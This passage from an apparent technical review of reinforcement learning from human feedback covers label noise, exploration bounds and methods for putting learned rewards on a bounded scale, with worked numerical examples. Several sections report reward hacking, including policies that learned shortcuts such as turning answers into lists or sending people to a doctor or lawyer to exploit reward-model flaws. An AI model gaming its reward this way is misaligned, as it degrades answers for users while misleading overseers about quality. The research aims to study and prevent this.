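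Im and Li expect the bound to hold with the average flip rate if the rate varies between examples. That can't be true in general, because if all the flips fall on one cluster and affect more than half of its labels, the model can learn the wrong answer for that cluster even if the average rate is below one half.

### Why proofs assume a bounded true reward

Most proofs about learning from comparisons assume that the true rewards lie within a known range of width R. This is an assumption about people's preferences, and a designer cannot make it true by clipping the learned reward.

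The assumption is needed because one-sided comparisons carry little information. The factor p(1 − p), which set the curvature of the loss for a single pair, also measures the information in one comparison, as Liu and colleagues show. It falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.0066 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.5 therefore takes 16 labels when the gap is 0, 600 when it is 5 and 88,000 when it is 10. In the worst case, the number of labels needed grows roughly as e^R, and without a limit on R there is no guarantee.

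The difference between a gap of 5 and a gap of 10 matters when two good responses have been compared only with a bad one, even though the better response nearly always wins at either gap. If the good responses have rewards of 10 and 8 and the bad one has 0, they beat it 99.995% and 99.97% of the time, and it takes about 18,000 comparisons for each to tell them apart. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, so a handful of labels is enough.

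*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into an algorithm for online RLHF, where the policy keeps generating new responses for people to compare. Training runs in about R stages. In each stage, people compare the learner's responses with those of a fixed opponent policy, and the resulting policy becomes the next opponent. The algorithm also favours responses that might have a high probability of winning, whereas earlier methods favoured those that might have a high reward.

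The proof converts win rates into rewards without an exponential factor. If a response scores at most 1 point more than the opponent's, its shortfall from the best possible reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability. This condition fails when the opponent is weak, but each stage still improves on the opponent by a constant amount, so about R stages produce one that is strong enough. To come within ε of the best reward, the algorithm needs on the order of d · R⁷/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms. The result assumes that preference probabilities are linear in d known features and that the KL penalty shrinks as the data grow.

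This answers an open question, because earlier researchers had suspected that the exponential was unavoidable. The practical benefit is less clear, since R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R exceeds about 21. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million and e^R is about 22,000, though the bounds also contain other constants. In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a reward model in place of annotators, the new method had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, against 72.4% for repeated rounds of DPO. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues changed only the source of one of the two responses being compared. After three rounds of DPO, drawing both responses from the current policy gave a win rate of 91.2% against the starting policy, while drawing one from the starting policy gave 89.4%.

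Some earlier methods can actually need an exponential number of rounds, so the problem is not just in their proofs. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. An earlier method draws both responses from its current policy, and it can keep comparing the two bad ones with each other. With probability at least 16%, it stays at least 0.5 below the best value of the KL-penalised objective for e^(R/β)/2 rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds when R = 1 and β = 0.1. Li and Yan's alternative compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and its guarantee is polynomial in R. They prove this for a finite set of responses to a single prompt.

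None of these proofs includes random flips, but flips give more reason to compare close opponents. At η = 0.1, they multiply the number of comparisons needed to measure a gap by 1.6 when the gap is near zero and by about nine when it is 4.

### Learning without planned exploration

Methods that seek out uncertain responses often take too much computation to run exactly on a language model. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner does not need them. Their greedy algorithm fits a reward to the data so far and adopts the policy that would be best if that reward were correct. It then compares one response from this policy with one from the starting policy.

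The proof relies on the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the closed-form best policy gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times the probability that the starting policy gives it. The starting policy therefore produces every useful response often enough to learn about it. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from the best policy grows only as log T. With a fixed dataset that covers the starting policy's responses well, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy is proportional to 1/ε, rather than the usual 1/ε² without a KL penalty.

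The constants in the online guarantee still include an exponential factor, e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.02, which Li and Yan give as a typical value for OpenAI's InstructGPT model, it is about 5 × 10²¹. The simulations used β = 1 and only six possible responses, so they did not test the difficult case. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) improves the dependence on training time. Under its assumptions, a candidate reward leads either to an optimal policy or to one worse by at least a fixed amount, and the total shortfall stays below a constant however long training runs. But its bound on how far the policy can move still grows exponentially with the largest reward divided by β.

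Wu and colleagues also prove a version without Bradley–Terry rewards, in which the policy maximises its probability of winning. That probability lies between 0 and 1 by definition, so they don't need to assume anything about the true reward's range, but the factor e^(1/β) remains.

### How much a larger dataset can gain

More comparisons bring diminishing returns even when every label is correct. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive the limit in a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average true reward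 can then rise by at most

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term in the minimum depends on how far the policy may move. The second depends on the amount of data, because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of n normal draws lies roughly s · √(2 log n) above the average. With p = 1, doubling M from 10,000 to 20,000 raises this data limit from 4.45s to 4.60s. The theorem also suggests increasing K in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset size, since a slower increase wastes information and a faster one risks over-optimisation.

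The same upper limit holds when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that achieves this rate of growth. They compare every pair among √(2M) responses and rank the responses by wins. Noise lowers the constant in this guarantee but not the rate of growth, because each response's share of wins averages over many labels. The argument also applies to uniform flips, which they do not consider. Flips multiply the differences in expected win share by 1 − 2η without changing the order of the responses, and averaging over more labels still removes the remaining randomness.

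To test the theory, they treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. In the noisy runs they drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward without noise and 95.1% with it. A curve proportional to log M explained 95.4% with noise, so the noisy runs do not confirm the square root. The noisy runs rule out much faster growth, since a curve proportional to √M explained only 77.5%.

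These percentages describe the shape of the curve, not how much the noise reduced the reward. Each response appeared in only one comparison, so any averaging had to come from the network's shared parameters rather than the repeated comparisons used in the proof. The changed labels were mostly close calls, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for. Uniform flips at a rate of 33.6% would be a harsher test, because they would reverse obvious comparisons as often as close ones and cap the learned gap for any single pair at 0.68.

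## How are learned rewards put onto a bounded scale, and what does each method preserve?

Engineers transform a learned reward to give it a scale that suits the training algorithm and to stop a few extreme scores from dominating. Linear methods, which subtract one constant and divide by another, only set the scale. Non-linear methods can also limit extreme scores, but they change how the policy weighs a safe, modest result against a riskier one that could be better.

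### Standardising and min–max rescaling

Standardising subtracts the mean m of a set of rewards and divides by their standard deviation s:

r′ = (r − m)/s.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) standardised the learned reward every 100,000 training steps to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. They chose 0.05 by experiment and describe deep reinforcement learning as very sensitive to the reward's scale. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source programs that train language models with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also standardise the reward of each new response.

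Scale seems to matter less for PPO. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that training went much the same with and without reward scaling. This is probably because PPO implementations often standardise the advantage (how much better an action turned out than expected), which cancels the reward's scale. The Atari agents instead learned to predict total future reward, so larger rewards led to larger prediction errors and larger updates.

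Standardising rewards does not confine them to a fixed range. In a batch of n rewards, a single outlier can lie up to √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean, which is 2 for five rewards and 22.6 for 512. If the mean m and standard deviation s come from earlier data, as they did between updates in the work of Ibarz and colleagues, a new reward's standardised value can be any size.

Standardising also stretches weak signals. Random label flips compress the learned reward, and standardising restores its spread but not the lost information. A reward model trained on coin-flip labels would have the same standard deviation as one trained on perfect labels. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this trade-off in robot tasks, where the raw rewards barely differed between actions and normalising them amplified both the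 differences and the uncertainty. Its remedy is to train several reward models, normalise each one separately and average the results, as Christiano and colleagues had done. The average keeps its size where the models agree and shrinks where they disagree, because their scores partly cancel. If three standardised models produced unrelated noise, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 1 for each model.

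Some designers divide without subtracting the mean, which preserves the order of the rewards only if the divisor is positive. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) divides a hand-written or otherwise prepared reward by the larger of 1 and its standard deviation. Rewards shrink if their standard deviation is above 1 and otherwise stay the same, and zero remains zero. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) divides the rewards learned for each type of user by their mean. It calls the result in a maze task "catastrophic" and attributes it to biased reward estimates. A negative mean is one way such a bias can arise: rewards of −3 and −1 have a mean of −2, and dividing by it gives 1.5 and 0.5, which reverses their order.

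Min–max rescaling maps the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1:

r′ = (r − min)/(max − min).

If the designer knows that the true reward runs from a to b, multiplying a learned reward on a 0-to-1 scale by b − a and adding a gives it the same range. *MODULI* (2024) applies min-max scaling to total future rewards in tasks with several competing objectives, and notes that the extremes found in a dataset aren't necessarily reachable. A new response can also score above the old maximum. If the old range was 0 to 30, a response that scores 45 is scaled to 1.5, so guaranteeing a bound also requires clipping.

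### Clipping, tanh and the sigmoid

Clipping replaces any reward above an upper limit or below a lower limit with that limit. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* standardises the reward and then clips it to the range from −δ to δ. The right limit was hard to find in a few trials because the reward model and human judges sometimes disagreed, and the paper recommends a loose limit combined with other constraints on the policy. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (2024), a paper on image generators, subtracts the mean, divides by a 90th-percentile reward and caps the result at 1, with no lower limit. The cap prevents a spuriously high score from pulling the model towards a bad image, but the model can still be pushed away from a good image that is wrongly scored very low.

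The function tanh(r) = (e^r − e^(−r))/(e^r + e^(−r)) smoothly maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The sigmoid σ does the same for 0 to 1, and tanh(r) = 2σ(2r) − 1. Robotics researchers often make tanh the last layer of the reward model, as Lee and colleagues did in B-Pref. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) also uses tanh when feedback arrives during training, but uses no final squashing function when the dataset is fixed. Some language-model developers apply a sigmoid to the centred reward after fitting.

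The table compares the methods on four ordinary scores and one spurious score of 30. The last column shows the spurious score's lead over the best ordinary score, divided by the range of the ordinary scores. This ratio does not depend on the units of the scores.

| Method | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 30 | Relative lead of the spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise | −0.63 | −0.54 | −0.45 | −0.37 | 1.99 | 9 |
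| Min–max | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1 | 9 |
| Standardise, then clip at ±1 | −0.63 | −0.54 | −0.45 | −0.37 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Clip at 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.67 |
| Sigmoid centred on the median | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Tanh, not centred | 0 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.005 |

Min–max rescaling gives a bounded range but does not protect against the outlier. Without the 30, the ordinary scores would become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Including it makes the distances between them ten times smaller, and standardising shrinks them by almost the same factor. Clipping after standardising helps only a little, because the outlier has already increased the standard deviation.

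The sigmoid is centred on the median, 2, which hardly depends on the outlier, so it keeps the four ordinary scores apart. Centring it on the mean, 7.2, would map all four to values below 0.015. Without centring, tanh maps 2 and 3 to nearly the same value.

Any increasing function keeps the spurious response ranked first. If the responses start out equally likely and β = 1, the trained policy chooses the spurious one almost always under the raw scores, 39% of the time under min–max and 31% under the centred sigmoid. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the min–max figure to 99.97% and the centred sigmoid figure to 93%.

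### What a linear method preserves

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged if the designer multiplies β by the same constant. In the five-score example, min–max divides every reward by 30. If β stays at 1, the KL penalty becomes 30 times as strong relative to the reward. Lowering β to about 0.033 would restore the original policy. A reported improvement from rescaling may therefore come only from the change in the KL penalty's relative strength.

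Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which behavior is best for a language model that receives one reward per response, or for a robot that receives a reward at every step, provided all the robot's episodes are the same length. If episodes can end early, the subtraction can make a worse behavior score higher. Suppose a walking robot earns 0.5 per step and either stays up for 100 steps or falls after 10, for totals of 50 and 5. Subtracting 0.8 from each step changes the totals to −30 and −3, so the robot now scores higher by falling early.

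A similar effect may explain a result in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which adds a final layer that keeps the learned reward between 0 and 1. Without this layer, performance deteriorated severely on some simulated robots. The paper suggests a possible link to the "survival instinct", a tendency of policies trained on fixed datasets to keep an episode going. For two robots whose episodes end when they fall, the paper mentions a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero but has no upper limit. If this explanation is right, the benefit came from avoiding negative rewards rather than from capping high ones.

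### What a non-linear squash can reverse

An increasing function preserves the order of single outcomes but can change the order of averages. Suppose a safe action always earns a reward of 2, while a risky action earns 0 or 5 with equal probability. The risky action has the higher average reward, 2.5. An uncentred sigmoid gives the safe action 0.88 and the risky action an average of (0.50 + 0.99)/2 ≈ 0.75, so a policy trained on the squashed reward chooses the safe action.

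The result depends on where the sigmoid is centred. With a reference reward of 2, the sure outcome is worth 0.50 and the gamble 0.54, so the original order returns. With a reference reward of 5, the policy can take too much risk. A sure 3 is worth 0.12 and the even chance of 0 or 5 is worth 0.25, although the sure 3 has the higher average reward. The sigmoid flattens as rewards rise above the reference, which favours safe choices, and steepens as they rise towards it from below, which favours gambles. The choice of reference response therefore also affects how much risk the policy takes.

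Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove exactly which changes to a reward preserve every choice between gambles over whole episodes. Apart from changing rewards on steps that the agent can never reach, only two kinds of change do so. One is multiplication by a positive constant. The other is a form of potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds

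γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward of each step, where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode, each state's Φ is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting value remains. If Φ is the same for every starting state, all episodes change by the same amount. A sigmoid, a tanh or a clip that changes the relative size of the episode totals does not belong to either kind, so it must reverse or erase some choice between gambles.

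Keeping every such choice is a stricter requirement than keeping the best policy. In a particular environment, the choices between gambles that a squash reverses may never arise, or may not involve the best action. They don't arise when a language model answers one prompt and the answer alone determines the reward. In that case, the closed form increases the probability of the highest-reward response by the largest factor relative to the starting policy, with or without the squash. Gambles arise when the outcome also depends on chance, as when an agent calls a tool that may fail or waits for a user's reply.

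Squashing each step's reward separately can change which clip has the higher total, even when nothing is random. Suppose clip A has step rewards of 5 and 0, and clip B has 2 and 2. A has the higher total, 5 against 4. After a tanh on each step, A's total is 1.00 and B's is 1.93. Skalse and colleagues show that even when annotators always pick the clip with the higher total, and can compare clips of any length, a transformation of the step rewards can preserve their choices only if it keeps the rewards in the same order and maps zero to zero. These conditions are not always sufficient, since tanh meets both and still reverses the order of A and B. The sigmoid fails the second condition because it maps zero to 0.5, which rewards the agent for making an episode longer.

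Skalse and colleagues also find that Bradley–Terry comparisons contain more information than error-free ones when data is unlimited. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of two rewards, not the distance between them, and the order is not enough to choose well between gambles. A reward model can learn these distances from Bradley–Terry comparisons, but squashing the rewards onto a bounded scale then discards part of that information.

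### Why each prompt needs its own centre

The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores is harmless under a linear method, but under a sigmoid it determines how much weight a comparison gets.

Suppose two answers to a cooking question score 7 and 9, and two answers to a tax question score −3 and −1. In each pair, the better answer leads by 2.

| Centring before the sigmoid | Lead on the cooking question | Lead on the tax question |
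|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0008 | 0.22 |
| Subtract the overall mean, 3 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Subtract the weaker answer's score | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Without centring, the tax question has about 280 times as much effect as the cooking question, only because of the constants. Subtracting the overall mean makes the two leads equal in this example, but only because the two prompts are equally far from that mean, and both remain on the flat part of the curve. Subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt removes the constant. Without centring, clipping at an upper limit of 5 would also give both cooking answers the same reward.

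The reference response's score also contains errors. If a wrong label raises it by 4, both cooking answers move down the curve, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.38 to 0.10. Averaging the scores of several reference responses reduces this risk, and the median is less sensitive than the mean to one bad score.

Offsets can also depend on the position within a response. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* gives a reward to each short segment of a response and finds that opening segments, which are often just greetings, tend to score lower. Subtracting one overall mean would penalise the policy for starting a reply, so the paper estimates a separate mean and spread for each position.

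### Bounds on single steps

Bounding the reward at each step only loosely limits the total for a clip. B-Pref's walking tasks use clips of 50 steps, and the reward model's tanh keeps each step's reward between −1 and 1. A clip's total can therefore lie between −50 and 50, and two totals can differ by almost 100. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 100 gives a preference probability within about 10⁻⁴³ of 1. An average difference of 0.09 per step is enough for a probability of 99%.

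The bound therefore hardly limits the probability that the reward model can assign to a wrong label. Applying tanh to the clip's total reward would be much more restrictive, because two clips could then differ by at most 2, and the predicted probability of a preference could not exceed about 88%.

Bounding each step's reward between −1 and 1 limits the error from any one frame that the network misjudges. With B-Pref's discount factor of 0.99, it also keeps the discounted sum of future rewards between −100 and 100, which gives algorithms that predict this sum a known range. Lee and colleagues introduced the tanh and an ensemble of three reward models to make reward learning more stable.

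They also plotted the learned reward against the true one over an episode, and found that the scales differed but the two were "reasonably well-aligned". The plots show policies trained with the Oracle teacher, which makes no mistakes, so they don't show what the tanh does with wrong labels.

Kharyal and colleagues measured alignment with a coefficient that compares how two rewards rank the same episodes, where 1 means perfect agreement and −1 a complete reversal. PEBBLE, the algorithm behind B-Pref's plots, scored 0.47 on walking, 0.88 on running and 0.35 on a task where a humanoid has to stand. Their own method, which learns from ratings and also ends in a tanh, scored 0.72, 0.60 and 0.63 on the same tasks. Bounded rewards can therefore agree closely or only loosely with the true ranking. Neither paper reports the same reward model with and without the tanh, so the effect of the bound is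 unknown.

### Labelling chosen and rejected behaviour +1 and −1

The simplest method assigns bounded rewards directly from the preference labels, without a reward model. *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024) gives every step of the chosen clip a reward of +1 and every step of the rejected clip −1, then trains a policy on this fixed dataset with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

The paper proves that if each reward must lie between −1 and 1, the best fit gives every step in the chosen clip a reward of 1 and every step in the rejected clip a reward of −1. This is because, under the Bradley–Terry model, raising any reward in the chosen clip or lowering any reward in the rejected clip makes the recorded choice more probable. With the paper's 20-step clips, the total rewards of the two clips then differ by 40. If rewards were unbounded, fitting a single label would push this difference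 towards infinity for the same reason.

If the label is wrong, every step of the worse clip receives +1 and every step of the better clip receives −1, so the error is as large as the bound allows. Even when the label is correct, the chosen clip's mistakes receive the same +1 as its successes.

A wrong label has less effect when the same step appears in many comparisons and the learner averages its rewards, as fitting by squared error does. For a step in n comparisons, the average is 2p − 1, where p is the share of comparisons its clip won, and one flipped label changes it by 2/n. If the step won all ten of its comparisons, one flip lowers its average from 1 to 0.8. Random flips at a rate below one half shrink the expected averages without changing their order, just as they do with win rates. A step that appears only once gets no benefit from averaging.

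In the paper's experiments, simulated annotators chose by the Bradley–Terry formula, and one label per pair worked about as well as ten. This suggests that label errors were not the main obstacle there. But Bradley–Terry errors are rare when the true totals are far apart, as they easily can be over 20 steps, so we can infer little from this result about annotators who also get obvious comparisons wrong.

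### A bonus that cannot outrank a test

A bound is also useful when a learned reward supplements a verifier. A program's tests give a coding agent a reliable reward of 1 or 0, but they do not distinguish a failed attempt that nearly found the bug from one that looked in the wrong file. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, add a learned bonus that distinguishes such attempts, and bound the bonus so that it never overrides the test result.

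The agent makes several attempts at each task, and the tests sort them into passes and fails. The same language model then compares attempts within each group, with the correct solution available as a reference, and says which is better and by how much. A Bradley–Terry model with a penalty on large scores turns these judgements into a score for each attempt. The method next applies five steps:

1. Standardise the scores within the group to obtain z.
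2. Set z to zero if it lies within a threshold δ of zero, and otherwise replace it with tanh((|z| − δ)/τ), keeping its sign.
3. Subtract the mean of the attempts that remain active, meaning those outside the threshold.
4. Divide by the largest absolute value among them, which gives a score q between −1 and 1.
5. Multiply q by a maximum bonus, a₁ for passes and a₀ for fails, and add it to the test result.

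A pass then receives at least 1 − a₁, and a fail receives at most a₀. As long as a₀ + a₁ is less than 1, every pass ranks above every fail, however inaccurately the model scores the attempts. In the main experiments, only fails received a bonus, with a₀ = 0.15 and δ = τ = 0.5.

The guarantee covers the order of passes relative to fails, but not the order among the fails. If five failed attempts had scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and a spurious 30, their bonuses would be −0.15, 0, 0, 0 and 0.15. Without the attempt that scored 30, the one that scored 3 would have received the 0.15. The penalty on large scores makes such an extreme value unlikely, but one or two wrong judgements can still change which attempt comes first.

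A small bonus can still have a large influence. GRPO, one of the training algorithms that Wu and colleagues describe, divides each attempt's reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, the rewards differ only in their bonuses, so the division makes a maximum bonus of 0.015 as influential as one of 0.15. A variant that compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others, without dividing, keeps the influence proportional to the bonus.

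The guarantee also does not extend to averages, because the order of single outcomes does not determine the order of averages. An approach that solves a task 20% of the time, and whose failures always rank last, earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.08 on average, which is less than the 0.15 earned by one that never solves it but whose failures always rank first. This is an extreme case, and a smaller a₀ makes it rarer. A squash creates the same problem with gambles.

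The method modestly improved accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 31.0% to 33.2% after 270 training steps and from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 34.4% to 35.5%. The standard deviations, between 0.5 and 1.7 points, come from repeated tests of the same trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs.

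Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9%, no better than the tests alone, so the gain came from the ranking rather than the added variation. Some of the gain may come from the judging model's access to the reference solution. The evidence for the squash is weaker. Accuracy was 32.0% without the threshold and the tanh, 32.6% with the threshold alone and 33.2% with both. These differences are smaller than the full method's standard deviation of 1.4 points.

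## Does a sigmoid of the learned reward make reinforcement learning work better?

In experiments so far, applying a sigmoid or log-sigmoid to the centred reward lets training run longer before the policy starts to exploit flaws in the reward model. It has not clearly produced a better policy than training on the raw reward and stopping at the right moment. No published experiment seems to test directly whether it also protects against wrong labels.

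### Sampling the responses that beat a reference

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from a definition of success. A response counts as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. The trained policy should then produce what the starting policy would have produced, but only the good responses. By Bayes' rule, that target is

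π_target(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x, y).

One way to sample from it is to draw a response from the starting policy, have someone compare that response with the reference, and keep it only if it wins. Raising P(good) to the power 1/β makes the selection stricter when β is small.

Training with a KL penalty multiplies the starting probabilities by exp(reward/β). The two expressions match if the reward is

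log P(good | x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)),

where r is the learned reward and y_ref is the reference response. The equality follows from the Bradley–Terry model.

With β = 1, the raw reward multiplies each response's starting probability by its odds of beating the reference, p/(1 − p). The log-sigmoid multiplies it by p, and a plain sigmoid by e^p. The table scales the weights so that a response exactly as good as the reference has a weight of 1 under each method.

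| Chance of beating the reference | Centred reward | Weight, raw reward | Weight, log-sigmoid | Weight, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.91 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.607 |
| 1% | −4.60 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.613 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99 | 1.98 | 1.63 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 999 | 2.00 | 1.65 |

Wang and colleagues compare two responses with 99% and 99.9% chances of being preferred to the reference. Training on the raw reward raises the second response's probability relative to the first's by a factor of about 10, compared with 1.01 for the log-sigmoid. If the reference is already a good answer, people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a learned reward probably can't measure it reliably. The raw reward therefore makes its largest changes on very weak evidence.

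The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one. It caps a response's advantage over the reference at log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the penalty for a low score keeps growing almost in proportion to the score. It therefore limits the effect of scores that are wrongly high, but not of scores that are wrongly low. If a wrong label leads the reward model to score a bad response 10 points above the reference, the response's weight only doubles. If the model instead scores a good response 10 points below the reference, its weight is multiplied by about 1/11,000, compared with 0.61 under a plain sigmoid. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) uses a similarly shaped curve from economics, with diminishing returns above a threshold and an adjustable penalty below it.

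The reference score determines where the curve starts to flatten. If it is far above what the policy can reach, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line and has little effect. If it is too low, the reward saturates while the responses are still poor. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as reference responses. For helpfulness, they drew 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy, trained two models to predict the mean and spread of those responses' scores, and set the reference score at the estimated 85th percentile.

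### What the log-sigmoid did in training

They trained a small PaLM 2 language model with PPO, using about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic. They used half of each set to train a reward model with 220 million parameters and the other half for reinforcement learning. They repeated the training with many values of β so they could compare policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. At every distance, the policies trained on the transformed reward won more often, whether the judge was a larger PaLM 2 model or a larger reward model, neither of which was used in training.

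Training on the transformed reward also produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores. Policies trained on the raw reward had learned shortcuts, such as turning helpful answers into lists and telling people with sensitive questions to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Both shortcuts were much less common in policies trained with the log-sigmoid.

Centring the reward without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference. The closed form predicts this, because centring only subtracts a constant for each prompt, and that constant cancels. Applying the log-sigmoid without centring gave worse helpfulness results than using the raw reward.

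This is decent evidence against over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls, but weaker evidence about wrong labels. The comparisons come from HH-RLHF, where one audit classified 18% of sampled test pairs as mislabelled. The training data surely contained errors too, but Wang and colleagues did not vary the number of errors. The larger reward model also learned from the same dataset, so it would have learned to reward any bad habit that annotators consistently rewarded, a weakness the PaLM 2 judge does not share.

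The same derivation gives a rule for combining goals. If the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent, the chance that a response passes both is the product of two probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of two log-sigmoids. Suppose one response beats its reference 90% of the time on each goal, and another does so 45% of the time on one goal and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the sum of log-sigmoids is higher for the balanced response, which is about 1.8 times as likely to pass both judgements (0.81 against 0.45). Under this rule, a spuriously high score on one goal can no longer make up for a failure on the other.

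In the tests with both goals, the sum of transformed rewards beat the best weighted sum of raw rewards even when the policy had barely moved from its starting point. Wang and colleagues attribute this early advantage to how the goals are combined, because little over-optimisation has occurred by then.

### Using the preference probability itself

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), draws M reference responses from the starting policy and gives the response y the reward

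(1/M) · Σ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_m)), summed over the references y₁ to y_M.

Each term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people prefer y to one of the references, so the average estimates the win rate against the starting policy and lies between 0 and 1. Gheshlaghi Azar et al. also reward a policy with preference probabilities. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) places such methods in a family that optimises win rates against either a fixed opponent or one that changes during training.

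Averaging after the sigmoid limits the effect of a badly scored reference. If one of ten references receives a score 30 points too high, the average reference score rises by 3, and centring on that average would lower the sigmoid's input by 3 for every response. Under PAR, the bad reference can lower a response's reward by at most 0.1.

Fu and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it is bounded and is steepest at zero, where the policy starts. Learning is fast while the policy's responses resemble the references, then slows as the responses' scores move into a range where the reward model is less reliable.

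### Two theorems about variance

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return, which is the total reward still to come in a response. It judges each token by comparing the outcome with the critic's prediction. Large and erratic returns make the critic's task harder, and its errors then pass into the policy's updates. The first theorem in Fu and colleagues' paper concerns this problem. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is less than 1, then

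variance of the return ≤ 1/(1 − γ)².

The return always lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), and a quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4.

Their experiments use γ = 1, which makes this bound infinite, but the variance of the return is still bounded. Apart from the KL penalty, the only reward comes at the last token, so the return lies between 0 and 1 and its variance is at most ¼. This holds for any reward between 0 and 1, so it gives no reason to prefer a sigmoid to min–max rescaling with fixed limits.

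The second theorem does concern the sigmoid, σ(z), where z is the centred reward. Suppose someone compares each response with the reference and reports a win (B = 1) with probability σ(z), or a loss (B = 0) otherwise. REINFORCE, a simple training algorithm, could use B as the reward. The theorem shows that σ(z) itself gives the policy's gradient the lowest variance of any reward with the same average for each response.

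The proof splits the variance into two parts. One part comes from which response the policy produces and is the same for every reward in the class. The other comes from randomness in the reward once the response is fixed, and it is zero only if the reward always equals its average for that response. Replacing B with σ(z) removes a variance of σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) from the reward, which is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 for a response that wins 99% of the time.

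The theorem is correct but narrow. It shows only that using a known probability is better than tossing a coin with that probability. It does not compare the sigmoid with the raw reward, a tanh or a clip, because its condition excludes rewards whose average differs from σ(z). It also does not remove the effect of label noise in the reward model's training data, because that noise has already shaped r before the theorem applies.

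The crucial assumption is that σ(z) is the true probability. If people would prefer the response 60% of the time but the reward model predicts 95%, the reward is 0.35 too high every time the policy samples that response. Lower variance then only makes the policy learn the wrong value more steadily.

### Are the reward model's probabilities right?

Fu and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing the reward model's preference probabilities with the same policies' win rates, as judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The two matched at first. Once the predicted probability passed 0.8, the measured win rate fell suddenly under the other reward-transforming methods, while PAR resisted the decline by keeping the probability lower. The theorem's assumption therefore fails for the high-scoring responses that a bound is meant to handle.

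A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a centred reward of 1.4. The sigmoid's slope there is 64% of its maximum, so PAR still rewards the policy for moving into the unreliable range, but less strongly.

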